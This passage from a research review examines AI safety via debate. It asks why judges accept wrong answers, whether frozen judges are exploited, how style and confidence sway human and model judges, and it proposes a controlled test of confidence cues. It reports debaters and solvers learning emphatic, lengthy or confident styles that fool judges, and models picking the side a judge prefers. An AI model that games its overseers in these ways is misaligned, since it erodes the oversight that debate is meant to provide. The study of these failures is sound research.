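None of the experiments compared a frozen judge with one that kept learning, so they show that frozen judges are vulnerable, but not that the judges failed because they were frozen or that further training would protect them. Kenton and colleagues mention updating the source of the reward during training as an alternative to debate. They expect debate to cope better with more capable models because it uses the model's own abilities to help the judge, but they did not test the alternative.

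Some results suggest that updating the judge could work. Kenton and colleagues found that training a solver on only a fifth of the questions hurt its results on new questions much more when it learned from correct answers than when it learned from the judge. They infer that tricks for fooling the judge carry over to new questions more easily than mathematical skill does. A judge might therefore learn to recognise these tricks from a fairly small set of questions with known answers.

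The tricks also don't carry over fully from one judge to another. Wang showed a Llama judge the wrong solutions that had fooled the Qwen judges. Those that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge had little or no success, and those that had fooled the stronger ones had only partial success. Changing the judge would probably disrupt the solver for a while, but the solver could immediately start learning to exploit the new judge's weaknesses.

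However, Wang cites work by Huang and colleagues, who found that more accurate maths verifiers could still be exploited, especially after fine-tuning. An updated judge could also overcorrect. After seeing many harsh critiques of right solutions, it might learn to discount all harsh critiques, including the accurate ones. It would then accept more right solutions but also more wrong ones, and $t-f$ might not improve.

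The weakened judge at Google DeepMind would be a good one to test this on, because it left the most room for improvement. Experimenters could run the same debates twice without word limits, once with the judge frozen and once with the judge regularly trained on a separate set of questions with known answers. They would need to use the same learning rate for the debaters in both runs and report how often the judge accepted right and wrong solutions. They would also need to train a new critic and a new solver against each finished judge, much as Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers against their verifiers.

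## Tests of what sways a judge: evidence, confidence, length and emphasis

Kenton and colleagues' critics learned to win with emphatic language and long critiques. Their arguments changed along with their style, so it's hard to tell how much style alone moved the judge. A few experiments come closer to isolating the effect of style, either by labelling how judges reached their verdicts or by rewriting one side's speeches. They used people or untrained models as judges.

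### Judges mostly err by accepting wrong answers

Elasky and colleagues asked untrained judges to mark a stronger model's answers as right or wrong. They tested five pairs of models on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model infers a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. Each judge saw the answers alone, with the proposer's defence, with a critic's opening, and with a full debate including rebuttals.

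In 14 of these 20 conditions, at least 70% of the judge's errors came from accepting wrong answers. This tendency is strong because 60% to 74% of the answers were right, which gave the judges more chances to reject a right answer than to accept a wrong one.

Dividing these errors by the share of wrong answers gives rough false acceptance rates for four of the pairs. The table leaves out the fifth, from Google's Gemini family, because its consultancy run used some different answers.

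| Judge | Answer alone | With the proposer's defence | With a critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 40% | 70% | 49% | 47% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 64% | 61% | 30% | 33% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 40% | 42% | 46% | 42% |
| Qwen3-4B | 32% | 38% | 32% | 43% |

When Opus 4.5 saw only the answers, it accepted about 65% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. After reading the proposer's defence, it accepted 96% and 70%. The difference, $t-f$, barely changed, so the defence made the judge more likely to accept any answer but hardly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose by almost 7 points, because most of the answers were right. A critic's opening roughly doubled the difference, to 0.5.

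Debate clearly beat consultancy for Opus 4.5, Qwen3.5-35B and the Gemini judge, but not for the other two. Part of the Qwen gain came from instructing the judge to distrust the proposer's defence. When Elasky and colleagues removed this and other sceptical instructions, the judge did better with a lone proposer, and debate's advantage fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points on their combined score for right and wrong answers.

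The three judges that benefited from debate gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals on 94% to 99% of questions. For the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, rebuttals changed 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and only 28 the other way. It became about 6 points more likely to accept a right answer and 11 points more likely to accept a wrong one. Rebuttals therefore made this judge more deferential but hardly changed its overall error rate.

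### Is it deference to follow a better critic?

The judges that benefited from debate did about as well as their critics and made similar errors. On the larger Qwen pair, the critic endorsed a wrong answer on 7.2% of questions and objected to a right one on 3.5%. The judge that read the critic's opening made these errors on 7.9% and 3.4% of questions. A judge that copied the critic's stance would have had almost the same error rates.

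Copying could also be the sensible choice. Suppose the critic is right with probability $a$, the judge alone is right with probability $j$, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the critic is right with probability

$$\frac{a(1-j)}{a(1-j)+j(1-a)}.$$

For this Qwen pair, $a$ is about 0.89 and $j$ about 0.78, which gives 70%. A judge should therefore side with the critic if it has no other information about the question, but if it also weighs the critic's reasons, it should recognise some of the 30% of cases where the critic is wrong.

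Elasky and colleagues think the successful judges did check the reasons. They had Claude Opus read samples of verdicts and label how the judge had reached each one. When a critic was present, the three successful judges had done their own checking in at least 91% of their correct verdicts. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate. No human has checked these labels, and a judge's written explanation may not reflect what decided its verdict.

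In the transcripts, judges do sometimes check the debaters' claims themselves. In one programming problem, the critic pointed out that the program accepted some impossible requests. The judge worked through an example that neither debater had given and found that the program's output didn't match the request. In another problem, the critic correctly objected that the program failed when the input was zero, but the gpt-oss judge claimed that the program handled zero as a special case, which it didn't, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

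A judge can also err by ignoring the speakers. In a third case, the proposer and critic correctly agreed that a program worked, but the Qwen judge overruled them by inventing a bug that the program explicitly guarded against.

The critic's stance was informative here partly because the critic could choose to agree, and its instructions for the programming problems said that it and the proposer could both win. In debates with assigned sides, a stance carries no information. Even a freely chosen stance may lose its value in training, as happened when Kenton and colleagues rewarded critics when the judge rejected a proposal, and the critics almost stopped conceding.

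An easy test would give the judge the critic's "agree" or "disagree" without the reasons. If the judge's verdicts changed as much as they do with the reasons, the judge would be relying on the critic's reputation. Experimenters could also compare how often the judge follows the critic when the critic is right and when it is wrong.

### People judging rewritten debates

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) rewrote one side of debates about four detective stories and left the other side unchanged. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The rewritten speeches were longer, used more jargon, kept returning to facts from the opening, or relied on a logical fallacy. Each of the 369 human judges judged one debate without having read the story.

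Side A always spoke first and accused the culprit in half of the stories. People chose side A 66.9% of the time when its speeches were rewritten and 49.7% when side B's were. The average shift towards the rewritten side was half of that difference, or 8.6 points, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2 points. The four kinds of rewriting had estimated effects of 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone.

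Nearly all of the average shift came from rewriting side B's speeches. People chose side A 70.8% of the time in the original debates, and rewriting its speeches did not visibly help it, perhaps because the first speaker already had an advantage. Only 72 people judged the original debates, though, so the pattern could be chance.

The rewriting also changed more than style, since the longer speeches included an extra supporting reason that a careful judge might count. The jargon version comes closest to testing style alone, but its 7.2-point effect could easily be due to chance.

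Liu and colleagues also screened the rewritten debates on six untrained language models, keeping a debate only if at least one model shifted towards the rewritten side and none shifted away. The 8.6 points therefore come from rewrites selected because they worked on models. These rewrites also worked on people, which suggests that people and models may share weaknesses, but showing this would require a comparison with unscreened rewrites.

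People identified the culprit only about 52% of the time, and did no better with the original debates. They evidently couldn't decide from the evidence alone, so style could have a large influence on their judgments. The effect of style might be smaller where one side has a decisive quotation.

Of the people who judged a rewritten debate, 196 explained their choice. Of these, 121 (62%) chose the rewritten side, but only 2 of the 8 who relied mainly on inconsistencies did. If those eight were no different from the rest, a result this low would happen about 4% of the time. But they were one of eight groups the researchers compared, and everyone who cited inconsistencies had judged the story that people found easiest. This result justifies testing whether looking for contradictions helps, but it is too weak to show that it does.

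The rewriting still swayed people who cited evidence. Those who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else who gave reasons, but they sided with the rewritten speaker in 31 of 45 cases. In one story, high-heel marks in a carpet pointed to the thief, while a colonel's large pockets made him look guilty. A judge who cites a physical clue may have noticed it because one speaker presented it better.

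People who correctly named the rewritten side afterwards had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Noticing the style may have made them less likely to be swayed by it. But they answered after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

Speaking order mattered more than the rewriting. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so any test of tone has to use both orders.

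### People and weaker models

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* varied the judge and the format rather than the style. Its five human experiments had 507 participants, and untrained model judges made more than 75,000 decisions. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of a debate, with three turns per side and up to 100 words per turn. Because both sides had the same model and word limit, a difference in skill or length is unlikely to have decided the outcome.

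Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, as described earlier, but consultancy made no clear difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

The human judges' gain in accuracy may be smaller than it looks. Many judges began with a false belief, so accuracy would have risen to 50%, more than half of the gain, if the debate had merely made everyone uncertain enough to guess. The percentages fit a sample of 92 judges, and with so few people 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. The experimenters could test whether debate taught the judges something by comparing it with a debate in which both sides present irrelevant arguments.

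They also asked some people about a related claim that the debate had not covered. A judge that had understood the evidence should do better on such claims than one that had only picked the better speaker. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

The two human studies have conflicting results on whether confident judges are more likely to be right. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, very confident verdicts after a debate were more reliable. In the detective study, people who rated their confidence 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. This matters for judges like the one Arnesen and colleagues trained, which learned from people's stated confidence as well as their verdicts.

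### Do models argue better for what they believe?

If a debater argues more convincingly for an answer it "believes", a judge can gain by following the more convincing speaker. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, using moral dilemmas and other questions with no agreed answer. They treated a position as a model's belief if the model kept to it over five attempts and after rewording, which left 145 questions.

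Four models debated each other on every question, and each pair argued both sides. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was untrained. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended positions that matched their beliefs. But when GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's beliefs higher in quality, particularly for clarity and relevance.

The judge may have shared the debaters' beliefs, which would explain why the better-written arguments lost. Companies train their models in similar ways, so Claude 3.5 Haiku may have preferred the same side before reading the arguments. Looking only at questions on which the two debaters held different beliefs would help separate the effect of a debater's conviction from the effect of agreeing with the judge.

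Carro and colleagues also described to models a judge whose views conflicted with the models' own, then let the models choose which side to defend. The models tended to choose the side the judge would like. A model's choice of side is therefore a poor guide to its beliefs if it knows what the judge wants to hear. A critic that is free to agree or disagree could also be swayed by the judge's views.

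The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether more persuasive debaters are right more often. A model can also argue sincerely for something false, and a judge that follows the model's conviction will share its mistakes.

### When confidence deserves weight

There seems to be little direct evidence on whether debaters' stated confidence matches how often they are right. Experimenters could measure this by asking debaters to give a probability for each claim, then counting how often the claims given 90% are true. Individual transcripts contain confident errors. In one of Elasky and colleagues' visual puzzles, the critic misread a 6 as a 7, called it an illegal color, and repeated the claim after the proposer had quoted the row correctly.

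As in the toy model of confidence and evidence, relying on confidence makes sense only while confident claims are true more often than less confident ones, but a debater rewarded only for winning will soon state everything with certainty.

Confidence stays informative if overconfidence is costly. On questions with known answers, trainers could penalise a debater by the squared gap between its stated probability $p$ and the truth, counted as 1 or 0. If the debater thinks a claim is true with probability $q$, its expected penalty is

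$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2,$$

which is lowest when $p=q$. On questions without known answers, the penalty has to come from an opponent who exposes the error and a judge who recognises it. Relying on confidence is then safe only if the judge can already weigh evidence fairly well.

### The missing cue test

In the closest test on a trained judge, Arnesen and colleagues planted two verbal tricks in speeches without changing the evidence. Both tricks swayed their untrained judge, but neither swayed the judge trained on human verdicts. It is unclear whether anyone has tested the effect of a debater's confidence in this way, or run such a test on a judge trained alongside its debaters.

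Such a test would start with debates about new stories in which one verified quotation settles the question. The experimenters would write three versions of each debate: one in which the honest side sounds confident and the other hesitant, one in which these tones are swapped, and one in which both sides sound neutral. Liu and colleagues provide a useful model for this rewriting, because they used separate plans for a speech's content and its style. People who didn't know the correct answer would check that the claims, quotations and length were the same in all three versions.

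Each version would also have a copy that replaces the decisive quotation with an irrelevant one of equal length. The experimenters would use both speaking orders and not use any judge to screen the debates. All the judges would come from the same base model: one left untrained, one trained on fixed debates, one trained on human verdicts, and one trained alongside its debaters and saved at several stages.

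Let $L$ be the log-odds that a judge gives the correct answer. The effects of tone and evidence are

$$T = L_{\text{honest side confident}} - L_{\text{dishonest side confident}}, \qquad E = L_{\text{decisive quotation}} - L_{\text{irrelevant quotation}}.$$

The other factor stays the same in each comparison. The experimenters would also report how often the judge accepts the wrong answer when the dishonest side sounds confident but the honest side has the decisive quotation.

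| What the judge learns during training | Effect of tone, $T$ | Effect of evidence, $E$ |
|---|---|---|
| To weigh evidence | Falls towards zero | Rises |
| To defer to confidence | Rises | Stays flat or falls |
| To rely on memory or on which answer looks plausible | Falls towards zero | Falls towards zero |

The training debates may justify some response to tone. If the more confident side was right in 60% of them, and tone was independent of the evidence, switching which side sounds more confident should change the judge's log-odds by $2\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx0.81$. A judge that would otherwise be 75% sure of the correct answer would be 67% sure when the wrong side sounds more confident and 82% sure when the right side does. A much larger swing would mean that the judge gives tone more weight than its training justified.

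If changing the tone flips 15% of verdicts, the test would need about 470 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change in accuracy at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 5-point difference between two judges' reactions would take roughly twice as many questions.

A judge could pass this test and still fall for another cue, such as bold text or legal jargon. The experimenters should freeze each judge and train a model to rewrite only the dishonest side's style, leaving its claims and quotations unchanged. If the co-trained judge had learned to weigh evidence, its false acceptance rate should rise more slowly than the untrained judge's and level off lower. If it had only learned to distrust its old debaters' habits, the rewriter should fool it with a new style about as quickly as it fools the untrained judge.
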